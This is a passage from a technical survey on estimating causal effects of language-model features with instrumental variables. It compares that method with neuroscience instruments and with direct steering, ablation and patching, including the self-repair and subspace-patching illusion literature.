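The smoking example is hard when b + ac is close to zero, and instrumental-variable estimation is hard when π is close to zero, because in both cases very different effects produce almost the same data. In the running example, an effect of −0.5 with a confounding covariance of about 1.8 would fit the data nearly as well as the true values. With 10,000 prompts, the Anderson–Rubin test rejects an effect of −0.5 in only about 18 per cent of samples.

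Both theories use the scale 1/√n. Staiger and Stock model a weak instrument with a first-stage slope proportional to 1/√n, and Uhler and colleagues note that standard methods need λ to be about 1/√n when the number of variables is fixed. With 10,000 prompts, 1/√n is 0.01. In the running example, the edit has a correlation of 0.02 with formal tone and 0.007 with the reply. Because 0.007 is nonzero but below 0.01, the example satisfies causal faithfulness but violates strong faithfulness at λ = 0.01.

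A theorem by Zhang and Spirtes comes closest to a formal connection. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent causes of X₃, which affects X₄. X₁ and X₂ affect X₄ only through X₃, as instruments would, though Zhang and Spirtes do not call them instruments. In a rival graph, X₄ affects X₃ instead, and X₁ and X₂ affect both. If the arrows from X₁ and X₂ to X₃ are weak enough, the two graphs produce almost the same data, although X₃ has a large effect on X₄ in one and none in the other. Zhang and Spirtes prove that no uniformly consistent test can always choose between the graphs, even under an assumption that small correlations imply small direct effects. They propose a test that returns "no conclusion" when X₁ or X₂ is only weakly correlated with X₃. Like an unbounded Anderson–Rubin set, this result means that the data cannot settle the question.

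Weak instruments and near-violations of causal faithfulness still differ in several ways.

An instrument can be weak without any cancellation, because the edit has one small effect on the feature. The researcher can also detect this weakness from the first-stage F-statistic. But in the smoking example, no statistic calculated from X and Y can distinguish a cancelled effect from no effect.

A valid instrument does not need causal faithfulness either, as the earlier example with uncorrelated A and Y showed. Robins and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normal errors, measuring more variables cannot produce a uniformly consistent test if the researcher does not restrict the causal graph. This result does not apply to an instrument, because the researcher restricts the graph by randomising Z and assuming exclusion.

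Much of the difficulty with causal faithfulness comes from using correlations to work out which variable affects which. In an example with three variables, all observed, Uhler and colleagues note that a researcher who knew the causal order would only have to test whether each arrow was zero, so near-cancellations would not matter. The order of a network's layers is fixed, so a reply cannot affect the activations that produced it. But knowing the order doesn't strengthen a weak instrument or remove confounding, and Robins and colleagues already assume a known order in their main theorem.

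### Three places where effects can cancel

An instrument can be weak because its effects on the feature through different routes nearly cancel. Suppose one unit of Z raises formal tone by 0.10 through a punctuation feature and lowers it by 0.08 through a sentence-length feature. The first-stage slope is then 0.02, and with 10,000 prompts the expected F is 5, compared with 101 without the sentence-length route. The instrument can still be valid, but the edit changes two other features substantially and formal tone only slightly. If the punctuation feature also raises Y directly by 0.002 per unit of Z, the bias is 0.002/0.02 = 0.10, compared with 0.02 without the sentence-length route.

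Effects can also cancel between routes to the output. In the running example, the edit changes Y by βπ = 0.01 through formal tone. If its direct effect δ is −0.01, the total effect is zero, so the estimate tends to zero, although steering would still have an effect of 0.5. Even with a million prompts and a strong first stage, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.14. Minimal pairs would not help if the two routes cancelled on every prompt, because the reply would never change. Spirtes and Zhang rule out this kind of near-cancellation. The edit, formal tone and the reply form a triangle, and the edit is uncorrelated with the reply even though δ is not zero.

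*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses a well-known example with the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller argues that this is common in neural networks, where one neuron may strongly affect a second, and the second may strongly affect the output, while the first has little overall effect on the output.

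Finally, effects can cancel across prompts. Suppose the edit raises formal tone by the same amount everywhere, but each unit of formal tone raises Y by 0.5 in business letters and lowers it by 0.5 in messages to friends. If half the prompts are of each kind, the estimate tends to zero. The average effect of steering is also zero, so the estimate is correct as an average, even though steering affects Y on every prompt. Estimating the effect separately for letters and messages would reveal this. The first stage can cancel in the same way if monotonicity fails, so that the edit raises formal tone on some prompts and lowers it on others.

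### Do trained networks cancel effects more often than chance would suggest?

The argument that cancellations are improbable treats the strengths of the arrows as random draws. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, objects that control systems cancel effects by design. A control system holds a variable steady despite disturbances. For example, a good thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so indoor temperature shows almost no correlation with the heat the boiler supplies, although the boiler strongly affects the temperature. Kennaway shows that such correlations stay near zero when the system's parameters change, so the cancellation is not a coincidence.

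Training adjusts a network's weights to make its predictions accurate, so it might also produce systematic cancellation. The best-known evidence comes from *The Hydra Effect*, which studied Chinchilla 7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named person played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, using 15 alternatives, and measured how the later layers changed their direct contributions to the logit (score) of the model's preferred next token.

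The later layers made up for part of the damage. Some attention layers began to contribute more to the preferred token, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that token's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23, the size of the removed direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in the response. The model was trained without dropout, which an earlier explanation had given as the cause of such behaviour.

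*The Hydra Effect* distinguishes two mechanisms that could produce this result. In *erasure*, a later component subtracts part of what an earlier one adds, and does so in every normal run. In *self-repair*, a later component acts only when an earlier one fails. Only erasure violates, or nearly violates, causal faithfulness in recorded data.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows how erasure can look like repair. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's score and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only the net effect, 0.3x, and the network seems to have repaired 70 per cent of the damage. An effect reduced to 30 per cent of its original size takes about eleven times as many prompts to detect.

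Other researchers have found components that do this. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small as it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, copy the correct name to the output. Two later heads then lower that name's score. When the researchers replaced the signal from the copying heads with one from unrelated names, the two later heads attended almost equally to both names in the sentence. The suppression therefore depends on the signal from the copying heads.

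*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides evidence that training produces such heads. It identifies the head that most suppressed a wrongly repeated name in each of three trained models (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters). In unmodified runs, these heads' outputs pointed in a direction that lowered the name's score, with projections of −6.22, −2.10 and −7.27 respectively. The models learned to copy names early in training and to suppress them only later.

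Opposing contributions may be very common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Oskin's finding that, across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as those for it. A model can still predict that token because only the token's score relative to other tokens matters.

Near-complete cancellation seems less common. *AtP* (2024) tests a fast approximation to patching, which can miss a component when its direct and indirect effects on the output nearly cancel. For two of the most serious misses, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the indirect effect had cancelled more than four fifths of the direct effect. But among all components with a direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77, so the total effect was typically larger than the direct one.

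Trained networks therefore contain systematic cancellation, though it is usually partial. It is harder to say whether they contain more than random weights would produce, because these studies do not appear to make that comparison. The heads that develop during training are the best evidence that trained networks contain more.

### What suppression would do to an instrument

Suppression does not necessarily bias an instrumental-variable estimate. A later head might remove 70 per cent of what formal tone adds to the reply, but steering triggers that head too, so β already includes the suppression. If the head also removes 70 per cent of what every other route adds, β and δ shrink by the same proportion, so the relative bias stays the same.

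Suppose a prompt edit changes a layer-5 feature that raises formal tone by 0.02 and also activates a head that makes polite replies less likely. If the head responds by a route that avoids formal tone, the estimate of formal tone's effect on Y is biased. For example, if the edit raises Y by 0.01 through formal tone and lowers it by 0.007 through the head, the estimate tends to 0.003/0.02 = 0.15 instead of 0.5. Suppression of this kind would make an instrument's direct effect tend to oppose its effect through formal tone, so estimates would tend to understate the effect of formal tone. No experiment described here has tested this for a prompt edit.

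### Does repair after ablation occur in normal runs?

Much of the evidence for self-repair comes from ablation, which puts a network in a state it never reaches on its own. Instrumental-variable estimates use unedited runs, in which every component is working. A backup that starts only after damage would not affect those runs, so this evidence could lead us to overestimate how much effects cancel in recorded data.

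*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the sources of repair in GPT-2 XL. After the researchers ablated ten attention heads, the model recovered 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from the remaining components contributing more than before, and the rest came from weaker suppression and from normalisation, a final step that rescales the residual stream. When they ablated twenty or more heads, the new contributions were at least twice as large as the recovery from weaker suppression. This supports the objection, since only the weaker suppression reveals a cancellation that was present in normal runs.

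The same researchers also found compensation without ablation, after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely but leaves every head active. They deliberately used a crude form of quantization, so the result does not show that an intact model behaves this way. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares removing a block of an image model with making changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block had computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, so it was not just a reaction to a large disturbance.

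Backups are hard to find in an intact network. GPT-2 Small has eight documented backup heads for completing a sentence with the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ablating heads one at a time barely distinguished these eight from the others, with a score of 0.603, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how each head's importance changed after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.941. Not every behaviour seems to have such a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no strong, compact replacement after removal of the circuit that represents whether something is alive, although it does not rule out a replacement spread across many components.

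Mueller distinguishes backup components, which the main component suppresses or pre-empts, from simultaneously redundant ones. In the second case, both components are active and either would be enough to produce the output, so removing one changes nothing. Mueller acknowledges that researchers had not yet demonstrated this case in large language models, where several causes of one output usually add up and each has a measurable effect.

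Simultaneous redundancy could affect an instrumental-variable estimate because it can occur in normal runs. Suppose formal tone and deference each make a polite reply almost certain, and most prompts have both. A small change in formal tone would then barely affect the reply. The estimate would be close to zero, which is correct for those prompts but doesn't show the effect formal tone can have without deference. Mueller recommends activating a component where it is normally inactive, as well as ablating it where it is active. A researcher limited to prompt edits could instead estimate the effect of formal tone on prompts with little deference.

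## Have instruments recovered causal effects in biological neural networks?

Neuroscientists face the same problem, since a neuron's activity may accompany a response without causing it. They have recently begun to use instruments, with some success in simulated networks, where they know the true effects. The evidence from real brains is weaker. One analysis of mouse recordings gave plausible results, but the true effects were unknown.

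### The stimulus as an instrument

In a typical experiment, an animal sees or hears a stimulus s while researchers record its neural activity r and its behaviour b. Jones and Kording (2019), in *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation question*, argue that neuroscientists who say a neuron "encodes" a stimulus usually mean more than a correlation. They mean that the neuron mediates the behaviour, so that the stimulus affects the behaviour through it. If the recorded activity were the only route, the stimulus would be a valid instrument, and the effect of the activity on the behaviour would be

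cov(s,b)/cov(s,r)

This is the ratio from the formal-tone example, with the stimulus in place of the prompt edit, neural activity in place of the feature, and behaviour in place of the reply.

Jones and Kording think the condition rarely holds, because researchers usually record only a tiny proportion of an animal's neurons. Suppose a flash of light makes a recorded neuron and an unrecorded one each fire two extra spikes, and makes the animal 10 percentage points more likely to press a lever. The ratio for the recorded neuron is 5 points per spike, even if the unrecorded neuron caused the whole change. Recording both neurons would show that the light affects both, but not how much of the 10-point change each one caused. A researcher who has all of a language model's activations faces the same problem, since a prompt edit changes many features at once.

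Jones and Kording describe four kinds of evidence that together make mediation more believable. The activity correlates with both the stimulus and the behaviour, silencing the neurons abolishes the behaviour, activating them produces it, and the same activity does not appear in parallel pathways. Silencing and activating neurons correspond to ablation and steering, and the condition on parallel pathways is close to the exclusion restriction. Few experiments provide all four, and Jones and Kording consider such experiments generally impossible in mammals.

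### The refractory period as an instrument

Optogenetics lets researchers use light to activate genetically modified neurons, but an ordinary light source activates many of them. In *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023) calculate that the light's intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance from its source, while the number of neurons at that distance rises with the square. Because a neuron's response falls more slowly than the intensity, the total activation of neurons is greater at 500 micrometres from the source than at 100. A light pulse is therefore not a valid instrument for any one of these neurons.

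Lepperød and colleagues use the refractory period instead. For a few milliseconds after firing, a neuron cannot fire again, so a pulse that arrives then activates its neighbours but not the neuron itself. Let Z be 1 if the neuron fired in the 2 milliseconds before the pulse, X be 1 if it fires in response to the pulse, and Y be 1 if a second neuron fires just afterwards. The estimate is

β̂ = (Ȳ₀ − Ȳ₁)/(X̄₀ − X̄₁)

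where Ȳ₀ is the average of Y over pulses with Z = 0, Ȳ₁ is its average over pulses with Z = 1, and X̄₀ and X̄₁ are the same averages for X.

The method treats the exact timing of a spike as random, which is only approximately true. When the whole network is active, the first neuron is more likely to have just fired, and the second is more likely to fire regardless of whether the first did. To correct for this, Lepperød and colleagues subtract the values of X and Y in the preceding time window from their current values. Economists call this technique *difference in differences*.

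They tested the method only on simulated neurons, because they knew of no recordings with known causal effects. In the simplest simulation, light activates neurons A and B, but only B affects a third neuron, C. Ordinary regression and cross-correlation, which counts how often one neuron fires shortly after another, both found a false effect of A on C. The instrument alone gave a slightly negative effect for A. With the correction, it gave an effect close to zero for A and a positive one for B.

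Lepperød and colleagues then simulated 480 larger networks that varied in size, stimulation strength and connection strength. For excitatory connections, the corrected instrument had a significantly lower mean absolute error than any other method, including regression with the same correction. In a separate set of simulations, the error of cross-correlation seemed to fall as the shared background input grew stronger, but only because its estimates all shrank towards zero. It remained worse at detecting which connections existed.

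The instrument did badly with inhibitory connections. In a network of 120 neurons, corrected regression estimated their strengths more accurately, and the instrument was the worst method for telling whether a connection existed. Lepperød and colleagues suggest that inhibition is hard to measure because it has a visible effect only when the second neuron would otherwise have fired. The instrument's errors also increased when the light reached a larger share of the neurons and when the network grew from 100 to 500 neurons. Lepperød and colleagues conclude that the method suits small or sparsely connected networks, or experiments that stimulate only a few neurons, rather than densely stimulated mammalian cortex.

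Even in favourable cases, the estimates needed about a million pulses to stabilise. At the simulated average of one pulse every 50 milliseconds, that would take about 14 hours.

A weak first stage is probably not the main reason. The simulated neurons fired about ten times a second, so a neuron would have fired in the 2 milliseconds before about 2 per cent of pulses. Suppose that half of the other pulses make it fire, and that each of these spikes makes the second neuron one percentage point more likely to fire. With 10,000 pulses, the concentration parameter μ² is already about 200, so the first stage is strong. But the second neuron's chance of firing differs by only half a percentage point between the two groups of pulses, and the standard error of that difference is one point. A strong first stage therefore doesn't guarantee a useful estimate when the effect is small. A million pulses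 would reduce the standard error to a tenth of a point.

### Laser light in a simulated fly brain

Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose to measure the direct effect of every neuron in the fruit fly's brain on every other neuron. They call these effects the *effectome*, by analogy with the *connectome*, the map of all the synapses between neurons. Their instrument is a laser whose power varies at random. The laser is a valid instrument if it affects the brain only through the neurons modified to respond to it, and if the researchers record all of those neurons. To separate the effects of several stimulated neurons, they need at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons, which is the rank condition again.

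For one laser L, one stimulated neuron X and one other neuron Y, the calculation has two parts:

cov(X_t, L_t) = a
cov(Y_{t+1}, L_t) = w·a

Here a is the laser's effect on X, w is the effect of X on Y, and L has variance 1. Dividing the second covariance by the first gives w. Measuring Y one step (1 millisecond in the simulation) after the light helps to meet the exclusion restriction, because a signal that passes through a third neuron has not yet arrived.

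Pospisil and colleagues tested the method in a linear simulation of 121,327 neurons. They made each neuron's effect on another proportional to the number of synapses between them, positive for excitatory synapses and negative for inhibitory ones. They then stimulated one neuron and recorded all the others. The estimates were accurate on average but converged very slowly. Even with the largest sample, they predicted the true effects no better than assigning every neuron the average effect.

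The laser was a strong instrument, with ten times the power of the noise, but estimation was difficult because there were so many effects to estimate. Only about 0.01 per cent of pairs of neurons share a synapse, so a typical neuron directly affects about 12 of the 121,327. If those 12 effects are equal, the typical error must be below about a hundredth of one real effect (√(12/121,327) ≈ 0.01) for the squared errors across all the neurons to total less than the squared effects.

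A weaker laser would have slowed convergence further. Pospisil and colleagues chose the ratio of laser power to noise by hand to get a reasonable rate, and they acknowledge that many other settings would be slower.

### The wiring diagram as a prior

To reduce the noise, Pospisil and colleagues use the connectome as a prior, a set of expectations that enough data can override. The expected effect μ is proportional to the number of synapses, with the appropriate sign, and is zero for neurons that share none. For one stimulated neuron, the new estimate is a weighted average of the instrumental-variable estimate β̂ and the expected effect:

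ŵ = (S·β̂ + κ·μ)/(S + κ)

S is the sum of the squared fitted values from the first stage, and κ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. S grows with the amount of data, so the estimate converges to the true effect even if the prior is wrong.

In the simulation, the prior reduced the total squared error at least tenfold at every sample size. With the largest sample, the estimates explained most of the variation in the true effects. But the conditions favoured the prior. Pospisil and colleagues drew the true effects at random around the values expected from the connectome. Although this made the expected strengths slightly wrong, every pair without a synapse had a true effect of exactly zero. They also used the best settings for the prior, which a researcher with real data would have to estimate.

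With a weak instrument, S is small and the prior largely determines the estimate. In the running example, suppose the researcher sets the noise variance to 1 and the prior's standard deviation to 0.5, so κ is 4. With 10,000 prompts and an estimated first-stage slope of 0.02, S is also 4, and the estimate lies halfway between β̂ and the prior. With a million prompts and the same slope, β̂ gets 99 per cent of the weight. The formula treats the estimated first stage as exact, so its uncertainty estimate doesn't account for the instrument's weakness.

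Measurements in the worm *C. elegans* suggest that the wiring between neurons can be a poor guide to their effects on each other. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, activated neurons one at a time in 113 living worms and recorded the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. They compared these responses with predictions from a model based on the worm's connectome. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the predictions were worse overall than a constant guess (R² was below zero). Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measured responses improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

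One reason is that neurons also release chemicals that diffuse to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms with a defect in this signalling, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. The comparison shows that neurons can affect each other where the connectome has no connection, which is where the fly prior has the least uncertainty. It doesn't test that prior directly, because Randi and colleagues averaged responses over 30 seconds and included signals that passed through other neurons.

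A language model's weights and input together determine every activation, so the weights could supply a more accurate prior than a connectome. But the fly prior gains most of its precision by ruling out effects between unconnected neurons. A language model's weights rule out far fewer effects, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which every later layer can read.

In simulations of more realistic, nonlinear neurons, Pospisil and colleagues found that the instrumental-variable estimate converges to the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each neuron responds to small changes in the others. The equivalent in a language model is the gradient, which a researcher who has the weights can calculate directly, without an instrument.

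A prior based on weights might be more useful to someone who has recordings from a fine-tuned model (one given further training) but weights only for the original. The original model's gradient could supply μ, and randomised prompt edits in the recordings could correct it. This is only a proposal. Fine-tuning may change the effect, and the prior would not remove the bias from an edit that also affects the output other than through the feature.

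Nobody had yet carried out the full fly experiment when Pospisil and colleagues published their proposal, although the techniques it needs existed separately. The experiment requires selecting a small set of neurons, recording their voltages, stimulating them independently at the speed at which neurons interact, and matching each neuron to the connectome.

### Spikes recorded in mice

The ratios above describe an effect at one fixed delay. In real recordings, spikes occur at irregular times and their effects may last for a while. *An instrumental variable method for point processes* (Jiang, Chen and Ding, 2023) extends the ratio to such data. A *point process* is a random sequence of events in time, such as a neuron's spikes.

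Suppose light activates one brain region on randomly chosen trials. Let f(t) be the average number of extra spikes that the light has caused in that region by time t, and let h(t) be the same for a second region. Let k(u) be the effect of one spike in the first region on the second region's firing rate u seconds later. If the effects of separate spikes add up and do not depend on when the spikes occur, then

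h(t) = ∫ k(t − τ)·f(τ) dτ

A Fourier transform rewrites each function as a combination of waves of different frequencies and turns this integral into a product. At each frequency ν,

K(ν) = H(ν)/F(ν)

where K, H and F are the transforms of k, h and f. This is the instrumental-variable ratio calculated separately at each frequency, so an instrument can be strong at some frequencies and weak at others. A long pulse of light mostly produces slow changes in activity, so estimating a rapid effect means dividing by a small number. In practice, Jiang and colleagues fit a smooth curve for k and penalise large coefficients, which makes the estimate more stable but adds some bias.

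The method also assumes that the confounders add to the second region's firing rate without changing the effect of each spike. In simulations where this assumption held, the error fell as the number of trials rose from 40 to 800. When it did not hold, the method could not recover the effect, which then depended on the distribution of the confounders.

Jiang and colleagues applied the method to real recordings from a smell experiment by Bolding and Franks. In half of 160 trials on eight mice, a one-second pulse of light activated the olfactory bulb, which sends signals about odours to the piriform cortex. The estimates suggest that a spike in the bulb increases activity in the cortex for less than 0.1 seconds and then reduces it until about 0.4 seconds. This fits the known circuit, in which the bulb excites both the main neurons of the cortex and inhibitory neurons that soon suppress them.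 A regression that didn't use the instrument showed no such suppression, and instead showed an increase between 0.2 and 0.3 seconds.

A second set of recordings came from 300 trials on 15 mice in which a toxin stopped the main cortical neurons from exciting other neurons. This removed part of the inhibitory circuit, and the estimated effect was much shorter. The regression found almost no effect in these mice, which contradicted Bolding and Franks's findings.

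These results support the shape of the estimated effect more than its size, because nobody measured the true effect of a spike. The light also activated many neurons in the bulb, and the electrodes presumably recorded only some of them. The estimated effect of each recorded spike would then include the effects of unrecorded neurons, as Jones and Kording's argument implies.

The precision of the estimates is also unclear. To construct a confidence band, Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled trials and measured how much the estimates varied. Their published formula divides this variation by the square root of the number of trials, although the variation already reflects that number. If they applied the formula as written, the band for the first eight mice is about 13 times too narrow.

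### What could replace light in a language model?

The fly and mouse studies use light that acts at a chosen place inside the network. The equivalent in a language model is steering by adding random amounts to a chosen neuron or direction, so recordings of normal runs do not contain it. A prompt edit is more like the sensory stimulus in Jones and Kording's argument, because it enters at the input and can reach the output by many routes.

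Artificial neurons have no refractory period. The closest equivalent is dropout of a single neuron, which is more random but normally happens only during training.

Sampled tokens provide randomness in ordinary logs, but using several raises a problem that neuroscientists also face. *Nonparametric causal inference for optogenetics* (2024) considers an experiment that stimulates an animal only when it approaches a lever. The approach affects the chance of stimulation, but earlier stimulation may also have caused the approach, so controlling for the approach in a regression can bias the estimate. Similarly, the text so far affects the probability of each new token and is partly the result of earlier draws. Adjusting for that probability is enough to estimate the effect of one draw, but estimating the combined effect of several requires methods designed for sequences of treatments.

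Estimates are clearly easier to check in language models than in biological networks, where even direct stimulation may not give the right answer. In a simulation in *A causal inference approach of monosynapses from spike trains* (2024), two unconnected neurons received a common input, and their spikes remained strongly correlated during stimulation by electric current or light. A researcher with an open language model can run the same prompt with and without an exact change to one direction, so the prompt's content cannot confound the comparison.

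Steering a feature directly would provide the known effects that Lepperød and colleagues lacked. A researcher could estimate the feature's effect from randomised prompt edits, then steer the feature on the same prompts and compare the results. The comparison should weight each prompt's steering effect by how far the edit moved the feature, as the instrumental-variable estimate does. Any large remaining difference would then come mainly from sampling error, curvature, or routes that bypass the feature.

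## When is an instrument worth using if the model can be edited directly?

Neuroscientists use instruments because they can rarely set one neuron's activity exactly, but a researcher who has a language model's weights can set any activation to any value. *Sequential Underspecified Instrument Selection for Cause-Effect Estimation* (2023) makes the general point that anyone who can intervene on the treatment itself can measure its effect directly in the experiment, and that instruments are for experiments that can only change something else. For most interpretability research, this is a strong reason to edit the model instead of using an instrument.

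### What direct edits measure

Let h be the activation, d a direction of length 1, and A = d·h, measured from its average. In the running example, one unit of formal tone raises Y by 0.5. Suppose a letter to a bank manager has A = 1.2 and a message to a friend has A = −0.8.

| Method | New activation | What it measures | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | h + c·d | Effect of adding a fixed amount c | 0.5 for c = 1 |
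| Ablation | h − A·d | Effect of resetting the feature to its average | −0.6 for the letter |
| Patching | h + (A′ − A)·d | Effect of giving one prompt the value A′ from another | 1.0 if the message gets the letter's value |
| Gradient | No edit | Rate of change for a very small steering edit | 0.5 per unit |

In a linear network, all four methods give the same effect per unit. In a nonlinear network, their estimates can differ because they move the activation by different distances. The gradient takes the least compute, since one backward pass gives the rate for every direction in the layer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) adds up these rates over successive output tokens, extending the method from a single prediction to a longer reply.

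None of these methods needs an exclusion restriction, because the edit changes h only along d and can affect the output only through that change. Comparing two runs of the same prompt also rules out confounding.

Direct edits also give far more precise estimates. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, steering 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.03. With the randomised choice between "do not" and "don't" as the instrument, and a first-stage slope of 0.02, it would take about 2.8 million separate prompts to reach the same standard error.

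When a direct edit targets an SAE feature, replacing the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction also deletes whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the decoded change to h, which gives h + D(z′ − z), where D holds the decoder directions and z and z′ are the feature values before and after the edit. An edit can also change behaviour just by disturbing the activation, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares each steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

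### Activations that no prompt would produce

The main objection to direct edits is that they can create activations that never occur in normal runs, so the measured effect may be one the feature never has in practice. Ablation can also trigger the self-repair described earlier.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily patching can push activations outside their natural range. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the horizontal coordinate of (1, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc even though each coordinate value is natural. They prove that patching coordinates will eventually leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinates. In trained networks, they also found measurable shifts from steering-like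 patches, SAE reconstructions and a method that searches for directions to patch.

An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part, and Grant and colleagues built a small network to show what can happen when they don't. The network assigns an input to class A if any of three units fires. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers added the average difference between the classes to two class B inputs, and the network then assigned both to class A. One changed class because the first unit fired, as it does for some natural class A inputs. The other changed only because the third unit fired, so that result isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

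Grant and colleagues can reduce these shifts by training the search method to keep edited activations close to natural ones. In a synthetic task, this cut the distance between the two distributions from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that an unused pathway could still become active even when the distance is smaller, and they have no general way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

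Some edits seem to keep activations close to their natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that steered, patched and noised activations in Gemma 3 all had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. This gives limited reassurance, because 95 per cent of natural pairs had a similarity above 0.997. A comparison of two neighbouring token positions provides better evidence. The edits shifted the activations by similar amounts at both positions but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result.

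This objection applies mainly to large edits. The gradient is computed at an activation that a real prompt produced. But even the gradient can indicate a large effect for a direction that never varies in normal runs.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a case where patching succeeds for the wrong reason. They illustrate it with a network that has one input x, three hidden values and one output:

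(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output equals the input, and the signal passes entirely through h₃. The value h₁ varies but has no effect, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Now patch along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, taking the value from a run with input x′:

patched (h₁, h₂, h₃) = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

y = 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The patch uses the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂. The output is then exactly what it would be for x′, so the direction falsely appears to carry the input to the output.

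Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small, on the earlier task of completing a sentence with the right name. They searched one MLP layer for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Patching along it removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, but patching the whole layer, including that direction, strengthened the preference by 8 per cent. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction from the residual stream passed the same check. Its effect was 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the preference, and 127.5 per cent remained.

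In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a good direction will usually contain an ignored part too. As a counterexample, they apply the check to h₃ in the toy network. The part that the output weights use is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone keeps only 20 per cent of the effect. The check would therefore reject the direction that everyone agrees is right.

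However, this result depends on leaving that part at its original length of 0.45. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the patch has its full effect, but so does the corresponding patch for the misleading direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's answer on at most 4.2 per cent of prompts. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. The change in preference is more relevant for measuring the size of an effect. The low rate of changed answers also doesn't explain why part of a layer had a large effect when the whole layer had almost none.

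*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the residual stream into subspaces that vary almost independently, so that a patch is less likely to combine values that would never occur together.

### Would an instrument avoid the illusion?

An instrument can still have this problem even though it uses only natural activations, as the toy network shows. Suppose the researcher chooses x at random and uses it as the instrument for each direction in turn.

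| Direction | Effect of steering by one unit | Instrumental-variable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 2 | None, because x never moves it |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The instrument correctly finds no role for h₂ in normal runs. But it estimates the same effect for h₁, which does nothing, as for h₃, because x reaches the output through h₃ whichever direction the researcher is studying. For the misleading direction, the instrument and the edit produce the same result. A researcher with the weights would do better to check how much a direction varies in normal runs and which part of it the later layers use.

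### Many vectors with the same effect

A further objection to steering concerns the choice of vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that many different vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the outputs respond to the activation. For any vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0,

J(v + v₀) = Jv

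To a first approximation, adding v₀ to a steering vector v therefore does not change the output, so a successful steering experiment does not show that v is the direction the model itself uses for formality.

The tests covered two language models and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors changed the measured traits very little, with average standardised differences of 0.12 and 0.13. Vectors from two extraction methods also had similar effects, although some pointed in very different directions. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors were more than 120 degrees apart.

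The mathematical argument is stronger than these experiments, which compare one steered run with another. Two vectors would also look equivalent if neither had much effect, and a random direction among thousands should rarely have much effect anyway.

Uncertainty about which direction represents the feature does not undermine the steering estimate for a chosen direction, which still has a definite effect. It causes more trouble for instruments. Suppose v₀ has length 1, is perpendicular to d and has no effect on the output, and a researcher takes (d + v₀)/√2 as the feature direction. Steering by one unit along it raises Y by 0.35, compared with 0.5 along d. If the prompt edit moves the activation by 0.02 along d and 0.06 along v₀, it moves the new feature by 0.057 and Y by 0.01. The instrumental-variable estimate is then 0.01/0.057, or about 0.18, half the steering effect.

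### Analysts who have only logs

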